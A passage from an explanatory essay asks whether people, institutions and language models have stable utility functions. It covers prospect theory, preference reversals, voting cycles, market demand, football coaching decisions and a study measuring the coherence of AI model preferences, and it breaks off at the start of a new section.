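where x_i is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and w(p_i) is a weight that depends on the probability p_i. In the words of Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the function v is "concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains". That is, each extra pound won or lost matters less than the one before, and losing £100 hurts more than winning £100 pleases. The weights exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones.

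In 1992 they estimated that for a typical subject v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size, and that

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

for gains. With these numbers, w(0.8) = 0.61, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.26. If we set the value of 3,000 at 1, the value of 4,000 is 1.29. The certain 3,000 is then worth 1 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.78, so the person takes the certain sum. The 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.34, so she takes the larger prize. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the larger one by more, because people treat the step from 80% to certainty as much bigger than the step from 20% to 25%.

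The reference point also helps explain why many people would turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this is very hard to explain with a utility function over total wealth. If someone would turn down this bet however rich she was, an extra dollar must be worth about 9% less to her for every $210 she gains. Once she was $10,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth about 1% of what it is worth to her now. She would even turn down a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win $1 billion. In prospect theory, she refuses the small bet because losses weigh more than equal gains, which doesn't imply that she would refuse the large one.

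Someone who fits prospect theory could have the same value function v and probability weighting function w all her life and still lack a stable utility function over how much money she ends up with, because her choices would depend on whether she saw a result as a gain or a loss. To predict her choices, we need to know her reference point in advance. It may be what she has, what she expected, or what her neighbour got, but in the experiments the wording of the question usually sets it.

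Ruggeri and colleagues found that prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices they compared, and expected utility theory for about 44%. The comparison favoured prospect theory because any pair that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory, and because Kahneman and Tversky had picked the questions to show where expected utility theory fails. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of probabilities and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory explains.

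### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of inconsistency in 1971, which depends on how people express their preferences. A typical pair of bets from this research is:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1;
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Suppose two bets are each worth about $3.85 on average, but one almost always wins a small prize and the other wins a larger prize less often. Many people choose the safer bet, yet many of the same people set a higher price on the riskier one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 subjects priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, so random error doesn't explain the pattern.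 Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

These reversals can cost people money. Suppose Ana prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the riskier one at $5, but prefers the safer one. A dealer sells her the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3.80. She has lost $1.20 and has no bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by anchoring. A person naming a price starts from the amount she could win, so a $16 prize pulls the price up much more than a $4 prize does. When she only has to choose between the bets, the chance of winning matters more. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished this explanation from circular preferences like Ben's, and found that circular preferences accounted for only about a tenth of the reversals, while most came from overpricing the riskier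 bet.

Economists were sceptical of preference reversals at first. David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show in 1979 that the reversals would vanish with real payments and careful instructions, but the reversals persisted. Experience was more effective in a 1990 experiment, where Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu acted as the dealer and took their subjects' money, and most of the reversals disappeared after a few rounds. Defenders of the coherence argument would expect this, but it required a dealer who kept exploiting the same mistake. Outside a laboratory, most people buy or sell a particular kind of risk too rarely to learn from it.

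### Consistent choices in one sitting

All these experiments test for inconsistency where a theory predicts it. Another approach is to collect many ordinary choices and check whether any utility function fits them.

Suppose Ana has €10 to spend on coffee and buns. On Monday a coffee costs €1 and a bun €2, and she buys two coffees and four buns. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four coffees and two buns. Each day she turned down the other day's basket, which would have cost €8 and left her €2 to spare. If she always likes having more, no single utility function fits both purchases.

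The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to any number of choices. If a chain of choices shows that the agent likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when she chose Y. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of choices satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function of this kind fits them all. Since few people pass perfectly, researchers also use his efficiency index, which measures how far they would have to shrink every budget to remove all the violations. If Ana had only €8 to spend each day, neither choice would show that she strictly preferred one basket to the other. Her index is therefore 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent person.

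*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) applied this index to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, with a different exchange rate each time. A computer then picked one of the choices and paid out one of its two accounts, each equally likely. The average index was 0.881, so budgets would have to be cut by about 12% to remove a typical person's inconsistencies. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier version, even though its 50 choices made it a harder test. In the Dutch sample, younger people and people with higher incomes or more education were more consistent. The largest of these gaps, between old and young, was about five percentage points.

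The researchers then compared households' wealth with the score of whoever handled the money. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more wealth. The figure hardly changed when they controlled for past income and other likely explanations, so consistency in the experiment seems to reflect something that also matters outside it. That needn't be a stable utility function, because people who are careful or good with numbers might both save more and make fewer mistakes in experiments.

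A high score also doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility. A person who always puts all her points in the first account scores a perfect 1, even when the second account would give her more points for the same 50% chance of payment. When Choi and colleagues also counted this kind of waste as an inconsistency, the average score fell to 0.733. GARP doesn't include independence either, so someone with Clara's attitude to risk could pass.

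The most important limitation is that all 25 choices took place in one sitting, with the same wording. Ana could score 1 in both January and June even if her preferences had changed completely. The scores also vary between sessions. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that such measures had low reliability in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. *Inconsistently consistent* reports a separate experiment on decisions about other people's payoffs, in which who counted as consistent often depended on the task, and repeating the same task gave at best moderate agreement. One reason may be that most people score fairly close together, so small changes can reorder them. A better test of stability would calculate a single index from Ana's choices in both months. If she scored 1 in each month but 0.8 on the combined list, each month's choices would fit some utility function, but no single function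 would fit both.

### From one test to another, and from one year to the next

Researchers have studied stability over time most closely for willingness to take risks, which they measure in three main ways. In behavioural tasks, people make choices, such as between gambles. For frequency measures, people report how often they smoke or speed, and for propensity measures, they report how willing they are to take risks.

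In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 people 39 measures of risk preference. If each person had one general attitude to risk, and each measure captured it well, the measures should have agreed closely. According to the summary in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind, and from 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. A correlation of 0.1 means one measure accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other.

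Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the measures themselves. If two underlying attitudes have a correlation of r, and the two measures have reliabilities a and b, the correlation we should expect to observe is

r × √(ab).

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying attitudes would appear as only 0.2. Frey and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to separate what the measures had in common from what was peculiar to each. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that a general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained, and specific areas such as health, driving and money accounted for the rest. Among 109 people retested after six months, the general factor correlated at 0.85 with its earlier value, far higher than many of the behavioural tasks did.

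The largest study of persistence is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025), in which Bagaini and colleagues analysed 358 measures from surveys that followed the same people over time. People's reports of their habits and willingness to take risks were nearly as stable as major personality traits, while behavioural tasks were considerably less stable. However, *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that attitudes estimated from two carefully designed choice tasks were "remarkably stable over time". These estimates also matched people's reports of their financial decisions, but had little relation to decisions in other areas.

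People do differ in lasting ways. Someone who calls herself cautious this year will probably still do so in five years, and will probably be more cautious than someone who calls himself reckless. But the ranking of people by caution can stay the same while their utility functions change, as would happen if everyone became twice as cautious with age. Rating your willingness to take risks as "7 out of 10" also doesn't determine what chance of 4,000 you would accept in place of a certain 3,000. Choice tasks do determine this, but they are the least stable measures. Time can also reverse a choice without any change in attitude to risk, as it does for people who discount rewards hyperbolically, a pattern Ainslie described.

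### Ten thousand gambles

Small experiments can't show how many different settings a single utility function would have to cover. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices from nearly 15,000 people on roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles, and trained neural networks to predict them. They first had the network find the utility function that predicted best, without assuming a formula such as x^0.88. They then did the same for the weighting of probabilities, and gradually removed other restrictions.

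Adding probability weights, as prospect theory does, improved on expected utility theory. Both theories assume that a person values each gamble separately and then compares the results. But with enough data, the networks that predicted best dropped this assumption and let a gamble's value depend on the gamble beside it. The researchers then found a simpler model that did almost as well. It contains more than one utility function and more than one weighting function, and features of the two gambles determine how much each function counts. One could write this model as a single utility function over pairs of gambles, but that function would not assign a value to winning £50 on its own.

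Some of this context dependence may come from the data. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues compared the dataset with an earlier one from a laboratory. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, the online participants chose it less reliably than the laboratory participants did, as if some of them weren't paying attention. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added the right kind of noise. This suggests that the patterns a model learns from people's choices can reflect inattention rather than preference, though it doesn't show that people maximise expected utility.

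Centaur, a model Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, covers far more than gambles. They trained a large language model further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story.

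Critics doubt that Centaur succeeds by thinking as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, when most people manage about seven. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the descriptions of some tasks and found that Centaur still predicted choices well, apparently from patterns in the participant's recent choices. Someone who has pressed the left button six times in a row, for example, will probably press it again, whatever the button does. This objection also matters for utility functions, which are useful only where they predict choices better than habit does.

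### Is there a rational agent underneath?

People who accept this evidence can still disagree about what it means. Many economists who study these effects treat them as mistakes. In their view, Ana has consistent preferences, but framing, anchoring and badly weighted probabilities distort her choices. They think a good adviser would work out what she really wants and help her get it.

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to do this in medicine. Suppose a patient says that living with her illness is as good as an operation with an 80% chance of a full cure and a 20% chance of death. If the cure has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, her answer, taken at face value, gives living with the illness a utility of 0.8. But if she weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's typical subject does, she treats 80% as if it were 61%, and the corrected utility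 is 0.61. (This example leaves out the correction for losses.) If the real operation has a 70% chance of success, the corrected utility implies that she should have it, although by her own account she would refuse any operation with less than an 80% chance.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016. They call it preference purification, and argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people's choices depend on context, but none of an inner agent whose choices don't. Infante and colleagues also deny that better reasoning would make people's choices independent of context. For example, a cafeteria customer might choose cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect logic, perfect memory and all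 the relevant facts, he may still want cake more when it is in front of him, without making any error of reasoning. If so, he has no preference between the desserts that is independent of where they are placed.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner agent. He takes a preference to be a judgement about which option is better, given everything the person cares about. Such judgements can depend on false beliefs or on things the person herself thinks irrelevant, and an adviser can try to work out what she would have judged without them. The adviser needn't suppose that this better judgement was already in her mind. If a patient refuses an operation because she has misread a 90% chance of success as 60%, we can say she made a mistake without assuming she has an inner agent.

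The misread figure is an easy case, because the patient would agree that she was wrong. Infante and colleagues replied that they were criticising the further assumption that preferences will become consistent across contexts once we remove the errors. Hausman's account doesn't guarantee this consistency, but an economist needs it to calculate a utility of 0.61. Armstrong and Mindermann's work on inferring goals implies that choices alone can't show whether the patient's extra caution is an error or part of what she wants.

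Some experiments test whether people keep their inconsistent choices after reflection. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people Allais's choices with written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and most of those who had violated it kept their choices. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between gambles and pointed out any conflicts. Many people said they wanted to follow the axioms, and many of them changed their choices to fit. These changes bring a person closer to having a utility function, but the experiment doesn't show whether she discovered preferences she already had or formed new ones when she saw the conflict. If she already had them, she should settle on the same trade-offs when she revises the same choices on different days and reads the arguments in a different order.

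## Do firms, governments and markets have utility functions?

Even if every person had a stable utility function, the firms, governments and markets they form might not. Harsanyi's theorem specifies the form a group's utility function must take, but it assumes that the group already maximises expected utility. Real groups mostly decide by voting, bargaining or trading, and none of these guarantees consistent choices.

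### A council that goes in circles

Suppose three councillors have a grant that will pay for a library, a pool or a road. They rank the options as follows:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Library | Pool | Road |
| Eve | Pool | Road | Library |
| Finn | Road | Library | Pool |

Dan and Finn prefer the library to the pool, Dan and Eve prefer the pool to the road, and Eve and Finn prefer the road to the library. Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the council's majority preferences form a cycle, like Ben's preferences between holidays. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

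Whoever sets the agenda can therefore pick the winner. If the chair wants the road, she first holds a vote between the library and the pool. The library wins, and then loses to the road. If she wants the pool, she starts with the road against the library, and if she wants the library, she starts with the pool against the road. She can still get any result she likes when the councillors anticipate the later votes, but she has to choose a different order. On the first agenda, for example, Dan knows that the library would lose to the road, so he votes for the pool, which then beats the road.

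Cycles needn't be common. If three voters are each equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle occurs about 5.6% of the time, rising to about 9% with a very large number of voters. Cycles never occur if the options lie on a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite. For example, if the councillors are choosing how much to spend on the road, the middle councillor's favourite sum beats every other sum. The council will then behave predictably until an election changes who is in the middle.

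In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a finite group has at least two members and at least three options. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

1. If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
2. How the group ranks x against y depends only on how its members rank x against y.
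3. No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Giving up the second condition has the odd result that a group can reverse its ranking of two options when none of its members do. Suppose each of five councillors gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third. Three rank the library first, the pool second and the road third. The other two rank the pool first, the road second and the library third. The pool wins with 7 points to the library's 6. If those two then decide that the road is the worst option, the library becomes their second choice and wins by 8 points to 7, although no councillor has changed her mind about whether it is better than the pool.

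Arrow's theorem rules out a general guarantee that a group will have a utility function because each of its members does, but some groups can still be consistent. Their members may never hold the combinations of rankings that produce inconsistency, and a group with a dictator is as consistent as its dictator. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences, such as Harsanyi's weighted sum, because it covers only rules based on rankings, which leave that information out.

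### A court that contradicts itself

Groups can be inconsistent in their beliefs as well as their preferences. Suppose three judges agree that a defendant is liable if she had a valid contract and broke it, and not otherwise. They disagree about the facts:

| Judge | Valid contract? | Broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
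| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

When a group judges a contract dispute, a majority can think there was a contract, a majority can think the defendant broke it, and a majority can think she isn't liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members and treats all members alike and all propositions alike.

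List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can become an agent by giving up the last of these requirements. The court could vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, and derive the verdict from the answers. It would then find her liable, although two of the three judges think she isn't. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has judgements of its own, which we can't infer from what most members think about each question. They also describe a procedure in which the group takes a provisional vote on everything, looks for contradictions, and asks the members to reconsider.

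These procedures make a group consistent, but the order of the votes can matter as much as it did for the council. If the court votes first on the contract and then on liability, it finds that there was a contract and that the defendant isn't liable. It must conclude that she didn't break the contract, although two judges think she did. To predict such a court, we need to know its procedure as well as its members' opinions. If it treats its past judgements as binding, its early cases also constrain its later ones, so the court is more stable than a committee that starts afresh at each meeting.

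### Consistent shoppers, inconsistent demand

Even without a vote, the combined purchases of consistent people in a market can be inconsistent. Suppose a coffee costs €1 and a bun €2 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. Ana and Ben each have €12 to spend per day. Ana always buys six buns and spends anything left on coffee, while Ben always buys six coffees and spends anything left on buns.

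| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 buns | 6 buns, 3 coffees |
| Ben | 6 coffees, 3 buns | 6 coffees |
| Total | 6 coffees, 9 buns | 9 coffees, 6 buns |

A simple utility function fits Ana's choices, such as one that assigns 10 to each of the first six buns and 1 to each coffee. A similar one fits Ben's. But on Monday, the pair could have bought Tuesday's combined purchases for €21, which is €3 less than they spent. On Tuesday, they could also have bought Monday's combined purchases for €21. If we treated the pair as a single shopper who likes having more, no utility function would fit both days.

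In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general this problem is. They studied how much more of each good consumers, taken together, want than they already own at each set of prices. These totals must vary continuously with prices and stay the same if every price doubles. Their combined value must also be zero, because people pay for what they buy by selling what they own. As long as no price is close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods, any pattern of demand with these three properties could come from perfectly rational consumers. The theorem doesn't establish how odd real demand is. Total demand would look like one shopper's if everyone spent an extra euro in the same way, but one person might spend it on coffee and another on buns.

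### Traders who bid at random

Conversely, a market can be efficient even when its traders aren't trying to maximise anything. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with six buyer and six seller programs that bid at random. Each buyer bid a random price between zero and what the unit was worth to it, and each seller asked a random price between the unit's cost and $200. The programs had no memory and no goal, and *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) says their strategy took one line of code. The market achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, nearly the same as a market of students, and the researchers spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the figure fell below 90%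 when the programs were also allowed to trade at a loss.

Most of the market's efficiency comes from its rules. If a unit costs a seller $150 and is worth $90 to a buyer, her ask can't be below $150 and his bid can't be above $90, so they can't make this wasteful trade. The auction also favours high bids and low asks. Buyers who value the good most can bid highest, so they tend to get it. Sunder describes a simple model in which one buyer and one seller ought to trade, but any number of less suitable traders can displace them. Even then, the market achieves at least about 80% of the possible gains on average.

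Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the experiment built part of individual rationality into its programs by forbidding buyers to bid more than a unit was worth to them. This rule is not really a budget constraint, they say, because a buyer could have more money than that. They also show that prices in the simulations don't converge, contrary to the original claim. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment's results but found that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction's rules.

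These objections limit what the experiment shows about prices, but traders who don't maximise can still produce an efficient market. So an orderly market doesn't show that its traders are rational, and rational traders may not produce an orderly one. An efficient market also has no utility function over who gets what. Goods go to whoever will pay the most for them, so if we gave one buyer's money to another, the same auction would distribute the goods differently.

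In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe markets, bureaucracies and elections as ways of summarising information. They take from Friedrich Hayek the idea that a price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. Official categories condense facts about a population, and election results condense opinions. Each summary leaves out many details that nobody can recover from it. Farrell and colleagues think we treat markets and states as agents because such large systems are hard to think about clearly.

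A summary has no goals, but people who act on it may ignore whatever it omits. In one of the article's examples, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 financial crisis was building. An institution that makes decisions using a few numbers can look much like a maximiser, even though its staff care about things those numbers leave out.

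### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who never fully settle their conflicts. The firm has separate targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit, and it deals with whichever target is causing trouble. If salespeople complain about late deliveries, the firm builds up its stock. If the finance department later complains about storage costs, the firm runs the stock down again. Nobody has to decide how many dollars of storage are worth one late delivery. In good years, the firm also pays its members more than it needs to keep them, so it can cut the extra in bad years without losing members.

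Cyert and March simulated how one department of a large store set its prices. For ordinary items, their program divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $12 would sell for $19.95. The program matched the real price to the cent about 95% of the time. The rule may have been quite profitable, but we can predict the price without knowing whether it was.

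In a 2019 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow examined pricing at 73 American chains of supermarkets, drugstores and general stores. To maximise profit, a chain should charge more in shops where customers are less sensitive to price. Suppose an item costs the chain $1. If raising the price by 1% always reduces sales by 3%, the most profitable price is $1.50, but if it reduces them by only 2%, the most profitable price is $2. Yet most chains charged nearly the same prices in all their shops, in rich and poor areas alike. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that this cost the median chain $16m a year in profit.

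Differences in average prices between chains were much closer to what would maximise profit. So modelling a chain as a profit maximiser works fairly well for its average price but badly for the price in a particular shop. People in the industry explained the uniform prices partly by inertia and partly by concern for the brand. If customers resent paying different prices in different branches, uniform prices may be less of a mistake than they seem.

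### Fourth down

Mistakes are easier to recognise when everyone agrees on the goal. For this reason the economist David Romer studied American football, where a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On fourth down it usually kicks, either for three points (a field goal) or to make the other team start further back (a punt). It can instead "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the other team takes over where the play ended.

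In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) expected to find good decisions in professional football, if anywhere. Head coaches earned about $3m a year, and more than a fifth of the jobs changed hands annually. The same choices came up repeatedly, and every team could see what the others did. He used the first quarters of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points having the ball was worth at each place on the field.

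Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed. It scores 3 points, but the other team then receives a kickoff, which is worth 0.6 points to it, so the net gain is 2.4. The net gain from a touchdown is 6.4. A failed attempt leaves the other team stuck in front of its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. If p is the chance of a touchdown, the team should go for it when

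6.4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 2.4,

which means when p is above 18%. The actual chance was about 45%, and going for it would have raised the team's chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams kicked all nine times.

Across the whole field, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. They went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better. He estimated that better choices throughout the game would win a team slightly more than one extra game every three seasons.

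Romer considered two explanations. Coaches, owners or fans might have an unusual objective, in which a fall in the chance of winning during the game matters much more than an equal rise. To explain why teams punted so often with one yard to go near midfield, the fall would have to matter about three times as much. Alternatively, coaches might want to win but rely on experience and intuition that made them too cautious. Romer pointed out that coaches' behaviour wouldn't change if they had an unusual objective, but better data and analysis would gradually correct it if they were making mistakes.

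For years, coaches' fourth-down decisions changed little. Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, knew of no evidence that coaches had responded to Romer's work. Teams went for it on fourth down 463 times in 1994, 456 in 2004 and 451 in 2014, but 766 times in 2024, according to Fox Sports. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* reports that they had already made a record 837 attempts with a week of the 2025 season left. With one yard to go, teams went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69% of the time early in the 2020 season, according to ProFootballTalk's *fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020).

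This favours the view that coaches were making mistakes, though they were slow to learn. But the game has changed too. Kickoff rules introduced in 2024 give teams better starting positions, though they can't explain the earlier rise. Attempts also succeeded 57% of the time in 2024, compared with 46% in 2014. Coaches' incentives may also have changed. A coach who punted to avoid blame would stop once owners and reporters began to blame him for punting.

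Analysts may also have overstated the number of mistakes. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) point out that the usual models estimate the chance of winning from hundreds of thousands of plays, which come from only about 4,100 games with a winner. All the plays in a game share one result, so the data contain much less information than they seem to. After allowing for this uncertainty, they found far fewer obvious decisions than analysts had claimed. Their criticism matters most for close calls, and less for the choice two yards from the goal line, where one option was clearly better.

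### One objective or two?

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, tried to infer coaches' attitude to risk from their choices. In their model, a coach compares options at a fixed percentile of their possible results rather than by their average result. A very cautious coach might choose the option with the best result at the 20th percentile, while a bolder one might use the 60th. They then found the percentile that best fitted the decisions from 2014 to 2022.

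No single percentile fitted the coaches' choices well. Coaches took more risks in the opponent's half than in their own, and more in later seasons than in earlier ones. When their team was far behind late in the game, they chose much as if they were maximising the chance of winning. At least some of the apparent shift between the two halves of the field may come from the method, which measures results in points, or from biases in the data, rather than from a change in the coaches' objectives. The researchers applied the same method to the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a program that maximises the estimated chance of winning everywhere on the field, and it also seemed bolder in the opponent's half.

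### When institutions do behave like maximisers

Football suggests a limit to Friedman's argument from competition between firms. Over a 16-game season, luck typically moves an average team's total by about two wins in either direction, while better fourth-down choices add about a third of a win. After n seasons, better choices have added n/3 wins, and luck has typically moved the total by 2√n. The two are equal only at n = 36, and few coaches keep their jobs for that long, so an owner who hires and fires by results will hardly notice poor fourth-down choices. Similarly, a supermarket chain can keep making a mistake that loses it $16m a year for decades if its competitors make the same mistake. Competition works much faster on a firm that pays twice the going rate for fuel.

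Accounting can make a company's decisions consistent without any business having to fail first. Suppose one division turns down a project that would return 15% while another accepts one that would return 8%. If the head office charges both divisions 10% for capital, the first will accept its project and the second will refuse. Both divisions then make the same trade-off, as Yudkowsky's hospital administrator does when he applies one price per life. This works only for what the accounts measure, so the divisions could still value a customer's goodwill very differently.

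A public body can get its trade-offs from its mandate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should provide. For about twenty years it worked with a stated limit of £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health. In 2015 Helen Dakin and colleagues examined its decisions up to the end of 2011. Cost-effectiveness alone predicted 82% of them, and they found no sign that the limit had changed over time. But a treatment had an even chance of rejection when it cost about £40,000 per additional healthy year, so the limit implied by NICE's decisions was higher than the stated one.

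This is about as close as a government body comes to having a stable utility function, but its stability depended on politics. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the stated range to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States, although inflation could have justified an increase many years earlier.

### Telling a goal from a coalition

A firm with a stable objective and a firm run by a shifting coalition may make the same decisions for years. Their decisions should differ when the coalition's membership, the agenda or the order of complaints changes but nothing relevant to the objective does. We could compare two months in which a firm had the same orders, stock and storage costs, but the latest complaint was about late deliveries in the first and about storage in the second. Cyert and March's account predicts that the firm will build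 up stock in the first month and run it down in the second. A profit maximiser should do the same in both, unless it learns something new about its customers or costs from the complaint.

Changes of leadership provide another test. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar found that American managers who moved between large firms took some of their investing and borrowing habits with them. This is some evidence against the idea that each firm has its own fixed objective, although firms may choose a manager because they already want to change direction. Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches also differ widely in the risks they take in the opponent's half. If a team becomes bolder under a new coach, with much the same players and chances of success, then the preferences we fitted to its earlier choices were the old coach's rather than the team's.

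## Do AI systems have utility functions?

Researchers can test the coherence argument more directly on language models than on people or firms. They can ask a small model and a large one the same thousands of questions and check whether the large one contradicts itself less often. They can also repeat a question in separate conversations, so that no answer influences the next. If coherence grows with capability, as Yudkowsky and Omohundro expect, more capable models should come closer to having a utility function.

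### A score for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this test on models released in 2024 or earlier. They drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to give the same letter whatever the options are.

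They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0, a horse 1 and the fall in poverty 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the fall in poverty over the horse 84% of the time, and the fall in poverty over the kayak 98% of the time. If it in fact chose the kayak over the fall in poverty half the time, no set of averages would fit all three results.

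As models became more capable, measured by a test of general knowledge, the fitted utilities predicted their other choices more accurately. Circular preferences like Ben's also became rarer. A model answering at random would have circular preferences over a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more likely to pick the same outcome each time, whichever order the options came in, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete.

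That last inference is doubtful. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes has complete preferences about them, but it would show no confidence in either. A forced choice can't reveal a preference gap either. When a model answered "A" in both orders of the options, the researchers counted this as an even split and interpreted it as indifference. This made the fitted utilities more accurate, but a model with a preference gap might answer the same way. Adding a small bonus to one option, as in Ana's choice of jobs, would help distinguish indifference from a preference gap.

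The researchers also found signs of expected utility maximisation. They fitted utilities to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models grew, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election. A small average difference could still be consistent with systematic violations of the kind that Allais found. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

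The utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a smaller version of it changed little when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or placed long extracts of computer code before the questions. These changes are milder than the switch from gains to losses that reversed people's choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, but the results partly meet the requirement that a utility function be stable across wordings.

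Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear formula applied to a model's internal activity, as it processed a description of an outcome, could predict the outcome's fitted utility. The predictions were better for larger models. This is some evidence that the models contain something like a utility function and don't merely act as if they had one. But a model could represent how good an outcome is without using that information to choose what to do.

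### Where the models resemble people

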